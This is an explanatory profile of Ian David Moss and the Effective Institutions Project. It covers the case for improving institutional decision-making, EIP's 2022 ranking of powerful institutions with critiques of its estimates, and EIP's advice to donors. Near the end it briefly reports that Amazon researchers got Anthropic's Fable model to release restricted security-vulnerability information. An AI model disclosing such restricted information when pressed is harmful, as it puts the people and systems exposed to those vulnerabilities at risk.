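# Ian David Moss on improving institutional decision-making and AI governance priorities

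## Who is Ian David Moss, and why does he treat institutional decision-making as a cause?

Ian David Moss is a philanthropic adviser who co-founded and runs the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a small research and advisory organisation. EIP studies powerful institutions, such as governments, companies and large foundations, and advises donors who want to influence them. Moss works from New York and came to the subject from the arts, where he spent ten years building Createquity, a publication on arts policy and research. Since 2020 he has argued that improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) deserves donors' money and people's careers in its own right. By IIDM he means getting powerful organisations to choose better aims or pursue good aims more competently.

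Much of his audience belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective altruists group problems into broad cause areas, such as global health or AI safety, and compare them by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much additional effort can change things), and neglectedness (how little attention a problem already gets). Calling IIDM a cause area therefore means that it can compete for funding with work on malaria or nuclear war. That claim needs an argument because better decisions are valuable only for their consequences.

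### From arts research to institutions

Moss started out as a composer and arts administrator. He founded two performing ensembles, raised money for the American Music Center and took two degrees at Yale, according to Grantmakers in the Arts' *Meet the bloggers*. In 2007, as a first-year business student there, he started Createquity as a blog. He later became research director at Fractured Atlas, an arts organisation, where he designed Archipelago, software that maps who makes art in a region, who takes part in it and how it is funded.

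In 2014 he relaunched Createquity as a think tank, with a team that eventually grew to more than 40 paid editors and volunteers. They mostly reviewed existing research rather than running their own studies, and drew overall conclusions on questions such as whether the arts improve lives and who can afford to be an artist. They planned to work through a long research agenda and identify the most important issues in the arts before recommending action. The team completed seven investigations in three years. Each took hundreds of hours, and most members could spare only a few hours a week. Funding was also hard to find, because most arts funders give only within one region and the few national ones seldom support an organisation's running costs for long. Createquity received its last new institutional funding, a planning grant from the Mellon Foundation, in 2015. It ran out of money and closed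 at the beginning of 2018.

In *The Last Word*, Moss (2017) gave arts donors advice that he described as a mix of evidence review, informed opinion and inference. He compared the field to a theatre production with no director, where people pick their own parts, so some parts have two actors and others have none. He advised donors to find out who else is working in the field before choosing a role, and to look for one that nobody is filling. By that test, he thought new buildings were among the worst uses of arts philanthropy. The average arts building from around the turn of the millennium cost at least $21 million in 2005 dollars, and performing arts centres overran their budgets by 82% on average. Research and evaluation received 2% of foundations' arts grant money, though Moss admitted he was biased on this point because he had just failed to raise money for research. He also recommended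 programmes for older adults and hospital patients, because he had found good evidence of benefit and no large American foundation whose arts programme focused mainly on them. Most broadly, he suggested that the biggest problems in the arts might not be arts problems, and that donors should look to health care, wealth inequality and structural racism.

Createquity set out to rank the issues in one field before acting on any of them, much as EIP would later set out to rank the world's institutions before trying to improve any. Both projects relied on synthesizing other people's research, and both told funders to go where others were absent. But Moss became willing to consider a wider range of problems. In 2017 he was still advising people who had already settled on the arts. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from March 2021, Moss (2021) said he had embraced cause neutrality,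 the willingness to work on whichever problem offers the most good, and wished he had done so sooner. He still held that making the most of a less important cause counts as effective altruism, a view that had earned him "a lot of pushback" some years before.

Between the two projects he worked as a consultant. His clients included the Walton Family Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Australian state of Victoria. For the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, he spent more than 18 months on forecasting, decision analysis and risk, and recommended changes to the process that approved nearly $40 million of grants a year. One of his favourite tools was the theory of change, an account of how an activity is supposed to produce its intended result. Moss liked to build one backwards from the goal, because he found that founders become attached to their solution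 and stop asking whether another would work better.

The consulting years also seem to have changed his mind about evidence. Createquity was based on the idea that arts leaders had too much information and needed somebody to make sense of it. *Smart Decision-Making*, a 2020 magazine article by Moss, Coffman and Beer, argued that good, available evidence often goes unused because nobody has worked out which decision it is for. It opened with a preschool programme that Coffman had evaluated for the Packard Foundation, whose director praised the interim report but admitted having no idea what to do with it. An evaluation describes what happened, but a funder deciding what to do next must also consider costs, goals and guesses about the future that no evaluation contains. The article proposed, among other remedies, a decision inventory, in which team members list their upcoming decisions and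 sort them so that the hardest and most consequential get the most thought. If the article is right about why evidence goes unused, a better-funded Createquity might still have struggled to change what arts leaders did.

### A volunteer group becomes a charity

Moss opened a Facebook group on institutional decision-making in 2018. The year before, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, had published a profile of the problem by the researcher Jess Whittlestone. On 28 December 2020 Moss announced a working group with Vicky Clayton, a data science manager at a British research centre for children's social care, and Laura Green, who had co-founded EA France. *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* (Moss, Clayton and Green, 2020) described an all-volunteer team that planned to rank key institutions, review what improves their decisions, develop a research agenda, compile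 a resource directory and do a good deal of community building. The team hoped to make its first recommendations by the end of 2021.

The group took the name Effective Institutions Project (EIP) during 2021. Its early funding included $95,000 from EA Funds that year and $300,000 over 18 months from the Packard Foundation in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *Effective Institutions Project (EIP)*, which classes several of the group's partners as left-of-center. EIP operated for a time within another charity, the Nine Muses Foundation, according to EIP's fundraising page, *Effective Institutions Project*. It has since become a separate tax-exempt corporation.

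Grantable's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* summarises the corporation's tax filings, which start in 2023 with revenue of $435,000 and expenses of $56,300. Those expenses probably understate the year's work because the corporation was new. In 2024, revenue was $1,693,304 and expenses were $727,915, and EIP ended the year with $1.3 million in assets. Moss earned $145,333 as full-time chief executive, a fifth of that year's expenses. EIP also made two small grants for projects on AI governance, the laws, policies and organisational rules that shape how AI is developed and used.

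The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) has few sources of income. Impala's *Effective Institutions Project*, another digest of charity records, puts the largest grant EIP received in 2024 at more than $610,000, over a third of that year's revenue. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists $150,000 in 2024 for a project on American governance and another $150,000 in 2025 for general support. The Laidir Foundation, which Moss has advised since January 2023, also gave in 2025. EIP is tiny compared with the institutions it hopes to influence, and it has to work mostly by guiding how others spend their money. The Skoll Foundation's *Ian David Moss*, a short biography, credits him with guiding more than $250 million in grants and spending, a total that appears to span his whole career.

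### The argument for IIDM

Moss argues that central governments, multinational companies, large media outlets and rich foundations make decisions that shape the lives of enormous numbers of people, including many they never had in mind. He adds that a handful of organisations decide how well the world copes with problems as different as pandemics, wars and famines. Whittlestone wrote in 2017 that better decisions at important institutions "could improve our ability to solve almost all other problems", and Moss, Clayton and Green followed her reasoning.

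This matters only if institutions can change. To explain how they might, Moss and colleagues drew on decision analysis, which breaks a decision into parts: framing the question, setting goals, generating options, gathering information, reasoning about it, and committing to act. A process can fail, and be repaired, at any of these points. A ministry with excellent data may still choose badly because it considered only two options, or it may choose well and never carry out the decision. Moss and colleagues also included outside pressure among the ways to improve decisions, through changes to political incentives, regulation and the selection of leaders.

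Moss bases his claim that institutional decision-making is neglected partly on what he had seen at work. In two decades as an employee and consultant, he had seen how dozens of organisations worked. They had job titles, training and career paths for strategy, operations, evaluation and leadership, but almost nothing for decision-making, which is part of all four. People assumed that their colleagues already knew how to make decisions. Within effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) had no coordinating organisation and received far less attention than AI safety or animal welfare.

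The problem's scale is hard to dispute, but the claim that it is neglected should be narrowed to a gap in coordination and priorities. As Moss and colleagues acknowledged, operations research, organisational behaviour, policy analysis and change management have all studied institutional decision-making at length. They thought communication was missing between these fields, which often describe the same thing in different words. Moss added that most people who try to improve institutions never ask which institutions would do the most good if they improved.

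Tractability is the weakest part of the case. In 2020, the founders had a strong argument that better institutional decisions would do a lot of good, but mostly just hope that they could bring them about. A list of places where a decision can go wrong doesn't show that an outsider can fix them at an acceptable cost, in an organisation that may not want the help. The founders called whether any intervention could "reliably make a difference at scale" one of the most important outstanding questions, and planned their review of what works to find out.

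### What counts as an institution, and as an improvement

The founding post counted a centrally managed body of "one or more people" as an institution and left open whether parliaments qualified. EIP tightened this definition in August 2021, in a framework for choosing which institutions to work on. The framework defines an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually one with its own legal identity or a connected set of legal entities. The US Food and Drug Administration and newspaper companies qualify. "The media" and "the public" do not, although both limit what institutions can do. EIP calls an institution powerful if its actions can significantly affect the circumstances, beliefs or behaviour of many beings whose welfare matters morally.

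Under the framework, an institution can improve in two ways. One is to adopt better aims, such as by considering everyone its decisions affect and not just its members, customers or voters. Zürich's voters moved their city in this direction in 2019, when they roughly doubled its development aid budget and told it to consider evidence of cost-effectiveness. EIP conceded that wider concern is not always an improvement. A charity that defends an oppressed group does not obviously become more altruistic when it also starts to weigh the oppressors' interests.

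The other route is to take an institution's aims as given and make it better at pursuing them. The institution can get its staff to work towards the stated mission instead of their own advancement, spend the most time on its biggest decisions, consider more options, or predict more accurately. EIP's example was the Food and Drug Administration, which held back a vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic that other countries had approved, while a large American stockpile sat unused. EIP thought that preparing an emergency protocol in advance might lead to better decisions next time.

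EIP let users of the framework supply their own standard for judging which aims are better, and it also worked out two. The neartermist standard is based mainly on an action's effects on people in the coming years. It measures wellbeing in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is usually one point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. The longtermist standard is based mainly on effects on the far future. It measures success by the reduction of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. Both standards measure counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it, so a reform that other people would have won anyway earns little credit.

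Moss had reservations about the longtermist standard. In 2021 he said there was something "kind of imperialist, or at least foolish" about trying to settle outcomes for a distant future we know almost nothing about. He did not object to work on AI or nuclear war, since both could do terrible damage within present lifetimes, and he suspected that anything worth doing for the far future would also look worthwhile over the next hundred years.

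### When competence makes things worse

The competence route has an obvious danger, and the fullest discussion of it came from outside EIP. In the summer of 2021, Lizka V, a visiting fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tried to assess work on prediction markets as a form of IIDM and got confused about what IIDM was. In *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”* (2021), Lizka V concluded that people were using one name for two activities. Value-neutral work improves decision-making for anyone who uses it, as a new forecasting method does. Value-oriented work either tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

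The argument runs on a rough formula:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how far the institution's aims agree with the general good, and it can be negative. Decision quality is how well the institution serves its own aims, and the other factors include its power. Because alignment and decision quality are multiplied, better decision-making helps when alignment is positive and harms when it is negative. Suppose, for illustration, a company wants only to open giant factory farms and has an alignment of −2 and a decision quality of 1. With everything else held at 1, its benefit is −2. If consultants raise its decision quality to 3, the company picks better sites, wastes less money and builds more farms, and its benefit falls to −6. The same improvement at an institution with an alignment of +2 would raise its benefit from 2 to 6.

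Lizka V therefore found that value-oriented work has the clearer path to impact, and asked anyone proposing neutral work to trace how it would do good. Lizka V also considered three arguments for neutral work. First, most institutions may be fairly benign, so tools for everyone would help on balance. But a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest, and Lizka V knew of no analysis that ruled this out. Second, better decision-making may also improve institutions' aims, though Lizka V found no clear mechanism for this. Third, well-meaning institutions may adopt new tools faster than others do. Lizka V doubted this, having seen efficient organisations that do great harm and well-meaning ones that are slow to change.

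Moss replied in the comments on the post and agreed that the value-oriented approach was better overall. At first he denied that effective altruists did much value-neutral work, but he withdrew that objection as unfair when he saw that the label covered general forecasting tools. He still argued that professional life is so divided into separate networks that a tool open to everyone can spread mainly among well-intentioned people, and he believed this was happening with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Adoption figures could settle the question, but Moss offered none, and Metaculus was his only example. Even if he was right about Metaculus in 2021, people outside the network where a tool started have every reason to adopt it if it works well.

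He also thought the formula put too much weight on decision quality, which seemed to him to stand in for power, and suggested the term "institutional capabilities" instead. Aims and capabilities can also improve together. A charity that widens its mission to more countries has improved its aims, and may then be able to reach new funders and grow. Lizka V had suggested that good decision-making might help good institutions outlast bad ones. Moss was more worried, replying that institutions with bad aims have fewer scruples, and therefore more options, and may win the contest for power.

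Before the paper appeared, EIP had already warned in its August framework against improvements that serve an institution and harm everyone else, so Lizka V counted EIP on the value-oriented side. Anyone who uses the framework to assess a particular reform has to estimate the chance that it succeeds but leaves the world worse off because the institution cares too little about outsiders. EIP also designed a simpler version for comparing many institutions at once, and left out the risk of accidental harm on the grounds that such risks depend on the details of a reform. The omission still matters because EIP planned to use this version to rank the world's institutions.

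### The scoping survey

Potential supporters were less sure than EIP that IIDM should cover institutions' aims. Earlier in 2021, the working group had asked people what IIDM should include, and 74 responded. It recruited them through the EA Forum, its own Facebook and Slack groups, and direct invitations, including some to likely sceptics. Respondents rated nine broad fields and could then rate 67 narrower topics within them.

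The governance, leadership and culture of whole institutions ranked highest, with 77% of respondents calling it fully in scope and nobody calling it out of scope. "Determining goals and strategies to achieve them" ranked lowest, with 62% considering it at least somewhat in scope, including 23% who considered it fully in scope. The doubts were about goals rather than strategy. Of those who rated strategic planning separately, 96% considered it in scope, while support for including topics about goals, such as ethics, never got much above half. People who worked in a related field were more likely to consider the whole goals and strategies category in scope, at 77% compared with 50% of the others.

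The group also asked about its working definition, which included raising the "effective altruism alignment" of important decisions. Of the 43 people who commented, a large majority disliked the phrase, most often because outsiders might suspect an attempt to convert institutions to an ideology. Some even said that IIDM should serve whatever an institution prefers, a position that the factory-farm example gives reason to reject. By August, EIP was writing about alignment with the public interest instead. That wording is easier to defend in a government office, but it leaves open who decides what the public interest is.

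The sample was small and self-selected, and none of the respondents reported a background in AI safety or machine learning, so the results better reflect the views of people interested in the topic than those of effective altruists at large. Respondents rated what the group should do next, giving a synthesis of the evidence on what works a median score of five out of five. Funding recommendations, which later became a large part of EIP's business, scored three. A comparison of IIDM with other cause areas scored two, although a donor choosing between IIDM and malaria nets would need one.

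## Which institutions did his 2022 analysis rank highest, and how reliable is the ranking?

In March 2022 the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published *A Landscape Analysis of Institutional Improvement Opportunities* to identify the organisations where efforts to improve decisions would do the most good. Moss directed the project and was the lead author. Seven institutions made the top ten both for wellbeing over the next ten years and for existential risk over the next hundred. Four were technology companies: Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind. The others were the US National Security Council, the Executive Office of the US President and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The list is a decent guide to which institutions were powerful in early 2022, but much weaker evidence of where a donor could change anything, because EIP mostly had to guess how much each institution could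 improve.

### From millions of institutions to 41

Millions of organisations meet EIP's definition of an institution, so the team first had to narrow them down. It built a long list of 1,207 from existing lists, such as the Fortune 100 and lists of the largest private foundations, the top-ranked universities and the companies that spend most on research. It added government agencies and political parties from the biggest countries and the nuclear powers, and asked contacts to suggest powerful bodies in Latin America, Africa and Asia.

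The team also had an inventory of 55 global commissions from 2016 to 2021, on subjects from land use to media freedom, and counted which organisations the commissioners came from. The UN, the World Bank, Oxfam International, the African Union, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum came up most often, but none of the six was in either top ten.

Finally, the team wrote to 92 experts, including retired diplomats, foundation executives and journalists, and asked them to name at least five institutions "among the most powerful or influential in the world". Thirty replied. About a third of them had some connection to effective altruism or longtermism, and Moss was surprised by how closely their answers matched everyone else's. The US presidency, Congress, the Chinese party or government, and Meta were each named by more than a third of respondents.

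EIP used all this, plus some editorial judgment, to draw up a short list of 77 institutions. The list included every institution that at least two experts had nominated or that had links to at least four of the commissions. Volunteers then wrote three- to five-page profiles of 41 of the 77, and EIP graded each profile by the expertise behind it. Twenty-four were "Basic", meaning the author had done desk research without special knowledge of the institution. Seventeen were "Enhanced", meaning the author knew the subject, an outside expert had reviewed the profile, or both. None was "Robust", which required several outside reviewers.

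The project took 250 to 300 hours and ran on what Moss described as essentially a $25,000 grant. Even if all that time had gone into writing profiles, it would have come to about seven hours per institution. The haste shows in some factual errors. EIP described Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as vice premier, and credited DeepMind's AlphaZero with beating a Go world champion, which an earlier program, AlphaGo, had done.

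### How the model scored an institution

The last step was a model with more than 1,700 variables. It followed the simpler version of EIP's 2021 framework, which assumes no particular reform. In outline:

potential benefit = what is at stake × how far reform could improve decisions × the share of that improvement that would not happen anyway

The wellbeing at stake is the gap between the institution's plausible best and worst performance, measured in WELLBYs. The user estimates this gap for a typical year and for an extreme one, such as a year of nuclear conflict for the US military, and weights the two by how many extreme years to expect in the next ten. The user then scores the institution's likely performance from 0 to 100, with and without a massive but realistic reform effort, and deducts whatever other reformers would achieve anyway. Suppose an institution has a billion WELLBYs at stake,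 reform would raise its score from 50 to 55, and other reformers would achieve half of this gain anyway. The potential benefit is 1 billion × 0.05 × 0.5, or 25 million WELLBYs.

The existential risk version works similarly, and EIP's worked example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Published estimates put the existential risk from pandemics over the next century at up to 3%, and EIP guessed that the FDA could influence at most 5% of it. That gives 0.15 percentage points. Collapse of the food system added up to 0.005 points and all other risks up to 0.016, for a total of 0.171, or roughly a 1-in-600 chance that the FDA's actions would decide humanity's fate. EIP then guessed that reform could remove 60% of this, and that half of the benefit would come from other people's efforts:

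0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

EIP treated this as a ceiling and thought 0.0001 to 0.001 points more likely. That range doesn't quite match its other figures. EIP's more plausible estimate of the FDA's influence was 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 points, and multiplying that by 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.003, three times the top of the range. But this discrepancy is small next to the other uncertainties. The lowest estimate of pandemic risk that EIP used, 0.0002%, was 15,000 times smaller than the highest.

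### The two top tens

The two rankings shared seven institutions, and each added three of its own.

| Institution | Top ten for | Main reasons EIP gave |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Both | Retail and cloud services that much of the economy relies on; a likely major role in AI; less attention from reformers than other technology companies |
| Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party | Both | Near-total control of policy for 1.4 billion people; some openness to advice from Chinese think tanks and academics |
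| DeepMind | Both | Open pursuit of artificial general intelligence; many ties to effective altruism |
| Meta | Both | 3.5 billion users; control over what content spreads; a strong AI division |
| OpenAI | Both | Open pursuit of artificial general intelligence; small size and altruistic origins |
| Executive Office of the US President | Both | Military, executive and emergency powers; unusual freedom to change its own structure and priorities |
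| US National Security Council | Both | A central role in security policy and crisis response; a small, flexible staff |
| Google | Wellbeing | Search, YouTube and other products with billions of users |
| State Council of China | Wellbeing | Economic policy and technology regulation; a habit of seeking expert input |
| World Health Organization | Wellbeing | Direct relationships with health officials in more than 150 countries |
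| Alphabet | Existential risk | Ownership of Google and DeepMind |
| European Union | Existential risk | Rules that influence governments and companies elsewhere |
| US Congress | Existential risk | Control of budgets and laws; less partisanship on existential risk than on most issues |

Artificial general intelligence here means a system that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people across many fields. The thirteen institutions amount to about nine separate centres of power, since Alphabet owns both Google and DeepMind, the National Security Council belongs to the Executive Office, and the State Council carries out the party's objectives. To limit double-counting, EIP credited a parent body only with its direct influence over a subdivision, such as choosing the subdivision's leader.

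AI dominates the existential risk ranking because the risk estimates EIP used were generally much higher for AI than for other dangers. They came from a database of published estimates compiled by the researcher Michael Aird. An institution's score rises with the risks it can influence, so AI companies and the governments that might regulate them ranked highest. The World Health Organization did not make this list because the estimates for pandemics were much lower. EIP acknowledged that the ranking would be skewed if the database included too many estimates from researchers who were unusually pessimistic about AI.

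The overlap between the two lists surprised EIP, but the method partly explains it. EIP also included extreme scenarios, some of them existential catastrophes, in the ten-year scores, and credited institutions every year for preparing for them. Without those scenarios, the African Union scored highly because 1.3 billion people live in Africa and the organisation is still taking shape. However, the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo kept top rankings even on EIP's lower-bound estimates, and the big technology companies' ten-year scores came as much from their existing products as from AI. Moss later commented that in EIP's rough calculations, preventing global catastrophes was consistently hard to beat on cost-effectiveness, even over ten years. That holds only for donors comfortable acting on very uncertain estimates.

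### What the headline numbers imply

EIP put total existential risk over the next century at about 8%, based on an "eyeball synthesis" of Aird's database. It estimated that improving the 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15% of the total. The top ten accounted for just over 70% of that reduction, or about 0.84 points, which is the basis for EIP's headline claim that reform could eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk.

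For wellbeing, EIP assumed spending of $100 million on each institution, or $1 billion for the top ten. It estimated that this would produce between 900 million and 7 billion WELLBYs over ten years. It equated the higher figure with about 30 million lives, and at the same rate the lower one is about 4 million. The cost per life is therefore roughly $33 to $260, compared with EIP's benchmark of about $4,000 per child's death averted by anti-malaria charities. The cost per WELLBY is 14 cents to $1.11, compared with about $25 for malaria work. EIP's claim that reform could be 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the best charities is based roughly on this last comparison.

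The existential risk figures assume a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, with effects lasting 100 years. Moss explained this after a reader asked about EIP's summary, which mentioned $100 million a year over a century, or $10 billion in total. Under the single-commitment assumption, $1 billion would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point. The reader called this quite optimistic, having pointed out that a figure a hundred times smaller would be in line with other published estimates.

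EIP asked people not to take these numbers literally. It described them as something like an upper bound on the opportunity at each institution, only part of which a real campaign would capture. The numbers also exclude the risk of accidental harm. Moss said the team had worked harder on the relative scores than on the absolute ones.

EIP also costed the campaign behind Zürich's vote on development aid in its 2021 framework. The campaign's backers had given it a 9% chance of success, and it cost about $220,000. EIP's median estimate was 1,600 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, four times the figure for cash transfers to poor people but less than half the 4,000 for malaria work. We can't infer the value of reforming the American presidency from one city's aid budget, but the only campaign EIP had costed in detail was estimated to do worse than malaria charities. The claim of 20 to 200 times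 better therefore rests entirely on reforms that nobody had yet designed.

### Objections and Moss's replies

Moss at first shared the spreadsheet only on request, because he worried that people would circulate it without the caveats. A reader named Mathias objected that he couldn't change his views based on calculations he couldn't see. Moss then released the full model, but added that the survey and the profiles were useful whether or not people trusted the numbers. Publishing the model let others check the arithmetic but couldn't improve the inputs. An outside evaluation, which another reader suggested, would have been a stronger test.

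A harder problem is that EIP modelled only institutions it had already picked out as powerful. Another reader, Sam, argued that this couldn't support the conclusion that opportunities are concentrated in a few organisations, because powerful bodies are often harder to influence and a reform may need to succeed in a city or a receptive country first. Sam also suggested that spending $100 million on better advice from university careers services might do more good than spending it on the US president's office. Moss replied that the top ten's share of the benefits would probably stay above 55% if EIP modelled all 77 institutions on the short list. He also thought a donor could pay for early trials elsewhere as part of a campaign aimed at the larger institution. But he conceded that reforms with no particular target might be better value, and said his confidence in the concentration claim was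 "moderately low".

Sam was right about this. The other 36 institutions came from the same short list, and most were in its lowest tier, so we would learn little from adding them about the millions of organisations that EIP never considered. As a quick test, Sam proposed running a few obviously less powerful bodies, such as careers services or AI regulators, through the same model. The overlap between the ranking and the expert survey has a similar weakness. EIP noted that eight of the top thirteen institutions were also among the experts' most frequent choices, but a second nomination was enough to put an institution on the short list.

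Several readers thought the ranking reflected power much more than openness to change. One, who worked in AI governance, pointed to Meta, where employees had organised and gone to the press with little visible effect. The same reader noted that if the White House is easy to reshape, the next president can easily reshape it again. Moss answered that the scores already accounted for tractability, and that the team had assumed large, bureaucratic institutions were harder to influence unless it had evidence otherwise. He thought critics might be too pessimistic, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the president's chief of staff. Mutual contacts might get a reformer a meeting, but they are weak evidence that a decision would change. Moss admitted that the tractability estimates were "pretty fuzzy" for most institutions, because judging them properly takes inside knowledge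 that EIP didn't have.

Others asked whether it made sense to compare Amazon with Congress. A reader named Charlie said the gap in power between the US president and the Gates Foundation was like that between the Sun and the Moon, and that Meta can spread information in ways no president can. Moss replied that a list of technology companies alone would have the same problem, and that EIP had always intended to develop different strategies for different institutions. This is a fair defence of using one scale to decide which institutions to look at first, but the ranking doesn't help decide what to do about them, and Moss said specific reforms were largely outside its scope.

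### How the list has aged

EIP was right to expect the American presidency to matter for AI. The White House launched an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and a year later most of its 103 recommendations had seen progress, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). OpenAI also belonged on the list, though it had only about 250 employees in 2022. EIP left Google off the existential risk list because Google's own AI division was not pursuing artificial general intelligence as openly as some rivals were. EIP warned that this could easily change, and in 2023 Google merged that division with DeepMind.

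The largest gap is Anthropic, which was in neither top ten. EIP mentioned it in OpenAI's profile as the new organisation formed by safety researchers who had left. It described OpenAI and DeepMind as the two major laboratories openly working towards artificial general intelligence. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading developers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model any further, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that eight days after OpenAI published a governance proposal, Anthropic released its own, which called for a testing regime modelled on American aviation safety.

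Anthropic was about a year old when EIP published, and lists of the largest companies and best-known institutions are a poor way to find newcomers. EIP knew that its list might soon be out of date, since six of the top institutions were less than 30 years old, and hoped that later versions would study how organisations gain and lose importance. Newcomers can also seem important and then collapse. Moss agreed with a reader that leaving out FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruist causes, had been an oversight, but FTX went bankrupt eight months later.

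Amazon justified its place in the ranking partly in a way that EIP had not described. It became Anthropic's largest investor, and its researchers got Anthropic's Fable model to give out restricted information about security vulnerabilities. Amazon then phoned the White House to report this, according to the commentator Saunders in *AIPolitics 21* (2026). Power over AI may also be spreading. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, an endorsement of EIP for donors, argues that better algorithms, leaked models and cheaper computing are increasing the number of institutions that could matter. If so, a top-ten list will capture less of the opportunity than it did in 2022.

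The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) had planned a second, more robust version of the analysis for the winter of 2022–23. It surveyed its network of experts again in the summer of 2024, and nearly half of the respondents put the US president, Congress or both among their top five. In December 2024, EIP reported that the US federal government had come first in both surveys, including among animal welfare advocates and experts in the Global South. In both surveys, EIP asked which institutions matter most, so the results can't settle the dispute over which ones outsiders can change. EIP also said in December 2024 that an update of the 2022 analysis was forthcoming, but it does not appear to have published one by December 2026. It had intended to keep the ranking up to date, as GiveWell does with its list of top charities, but anyone who uses the ranking now is relying on profiles nearly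 five years old.

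## How does he advise donors who want to influence powerful institutions?

Moss and the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) advise donors to choose a very important institution, look for people who specialise in it, and fund them if they can explain what the institution will do differently because of their work. EIP worked out this approach in 2022, when it launched a small fund for such projects, and has since concentrated on donors interested in AI. Its criteria are public and mostly sensible, but it has published very little about which projects it funded or what they achieved, so outsiders have to judge the advice mainly by its reasoning.

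### Making better decisions inside a foundation

Some of Moss's advice concerns how donors run their own organisations. In his 2021 question-and-answer session, he said that people get so caught up in their habits that they fail to notice when they face an important decision. He suggested setting up tripwires in meetings and chat channels to flag these decisions, then resisting the pressure to settle them at once.

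He also told organisations to match the amount of analysis to the stakes. Many have fixed routines for analysing things that hardly matter, while their chief executive makes a much bigger decision in a single memo. He wanted teams to drop any information that could not affect a foreseeable decision.

His other main recommendation was to keep options open by running experiments that can be stopped, making one commitment conditional on another event, or hedging against several outcomes. For example, a donor hoping to change a ministry might pay for a six-month trial with one department before promising five years of funding. Sometimes there is one right answer and a donor should commit to it fully, but Moss had rarely seen such cases, and his clients more often committed too early. All this advice comes from his experience as a consultant, and he gave no evidence that foundations that follow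 it make better grants.

Moss also described how efforts to improve an institution can backfire. Outside reformers may make a change controversial when insiders were already close to achieving it. A reform may waste staff time by making them collect more information that nobody uses. A botched campaign can also damage relationships that a better one would have needed, although early failures sometimes help later efforts succeed. Moss thought reformers could manage these risks by moving carefully and working with people who understood the institution.

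### Four kinds of reform strategy

In its 2022 analysis, EIP sorted existing reform efforts by what the reformers specialise in. Issue-centred groups work on one problem, such as climate change or nuclear security, and approach whichever institutions can help with it. They know the policy details well, but officials with broader responsibilities may see them as a narrow interest group and be slow to trust them.

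Audience-centred groups choose a set of decision-makers, such as one country's policymakers, and work with them across many issues. The best of these groups have great influence over their chosen audience but very little elsewhere. Nobody coordinates who covers which audience, so some very powerful institutions get too little attention.

Product-centred groups promote one tool or reform, such as forecasting, prediction markets, a new voting system or transparency rules, as widely as they can. EIP thought these were often good ideas that reliably helped the institutions that adopted them. However, the groups tend to work with willing clients, who may not have the most at stake, and a single tool may do little for an institution with many problems.

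EIP argued for adding a system-centred strategy, which means looking for the best opportunities across all issues, audiences and tools, and then drawing on the specialists. It believed this approach had few if any precedents. EIP based its argument on the two main findings of its ranking. If the best opportunities lie in a few largely unrelated institutions, such as Amazon and the US National Security Council, a group that knows only one of them will miss the rest. And if the same institutions matter most for both the next decade and the next century, one search can serve donors who care about either period.

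A reader asked how this differed from a mixture of the existing methods, and doubted that a small organisation could master them all. Moss replied that EIP expected mostly to direct money, job-seekers and expert contacts to people running programmes, rather than run them itself. Where nobody was doing the work, it would help new projects find leaders.

By December 2022, "product-centred" had become "intervention-centred". "System-centred", which in March had meant a way of choosing among opportunities, was used in EIP's announcement of its new fund for a type of project that a donor could support, namely building, strengthening or coordinating the field of people who do the other kinds of work. EIP was now most interested in funding audience-centred projects, especially at the institutions in its ranking.

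EIP didn't explain these changes, but the preference for audience-centred grants fits its earlier argument. A generalist can compare Amazon with the National Security Council, but somebody who knows the council well is more likely to change it. EIP could compare institutions and pay specialists to influence them. This division of labour makes most sense if opportunities are concentrated in a few institutions, and Moss had only limited confidence that they are.

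### Knowing the target and knowing what to do

Some readers thought the ranking had skipped the hard part, which was how to influence these institutions. One asked how anyone would carry out EIP's suggestion to make sure that Alphabet's board understood AI safety. EIP also suggested a cross-party group in the US Congress concerned with future generations, and a National Security Council unit on existential risks from new technologies. Each suggestion describes a result, but not who would bring it about or why the institution would agree.

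EIP called these ideas speculative and told readers not to treat its list as a recommendation to start work immediately. It wanted donors to first fund deeper research into which strategies would reliably help and what they would cost. This order seems reasonable because working out how to influence even one institution takes a lot of effort, so it makes sense to begin where success would matter most.

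But that case weakens if some institutions are far easier to influence than others, and Moss's experience suggests they are. He said in 2021 that clients who looked great on paper didn't always let him achieve much, and that some of his most successful projects were with smaller or less sophisticated clients, who knew they needed help and gave him a lot of authority. The White House is unlikely to do that. EIP conceded that a good strategy for a second- or third-tier institution would sometimes beat a harder one for a top-tier institution. The objection is therefore right about the ranking, and EIP needed to find particular projects to answer it.

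### The EIP Innovation Fund

EIP launched the Innovation Fund as a pilot, with money from a private donor and from SoGive, a research organisation that advises donors. SoGive recommended £62,000 for the fund, mainly because running it would help EIP build a network for finding opportunities. The grant was one of six that SoGive chose from 26 applications. SoGive also encouraged EIP to say more about how it would find and choose projects.

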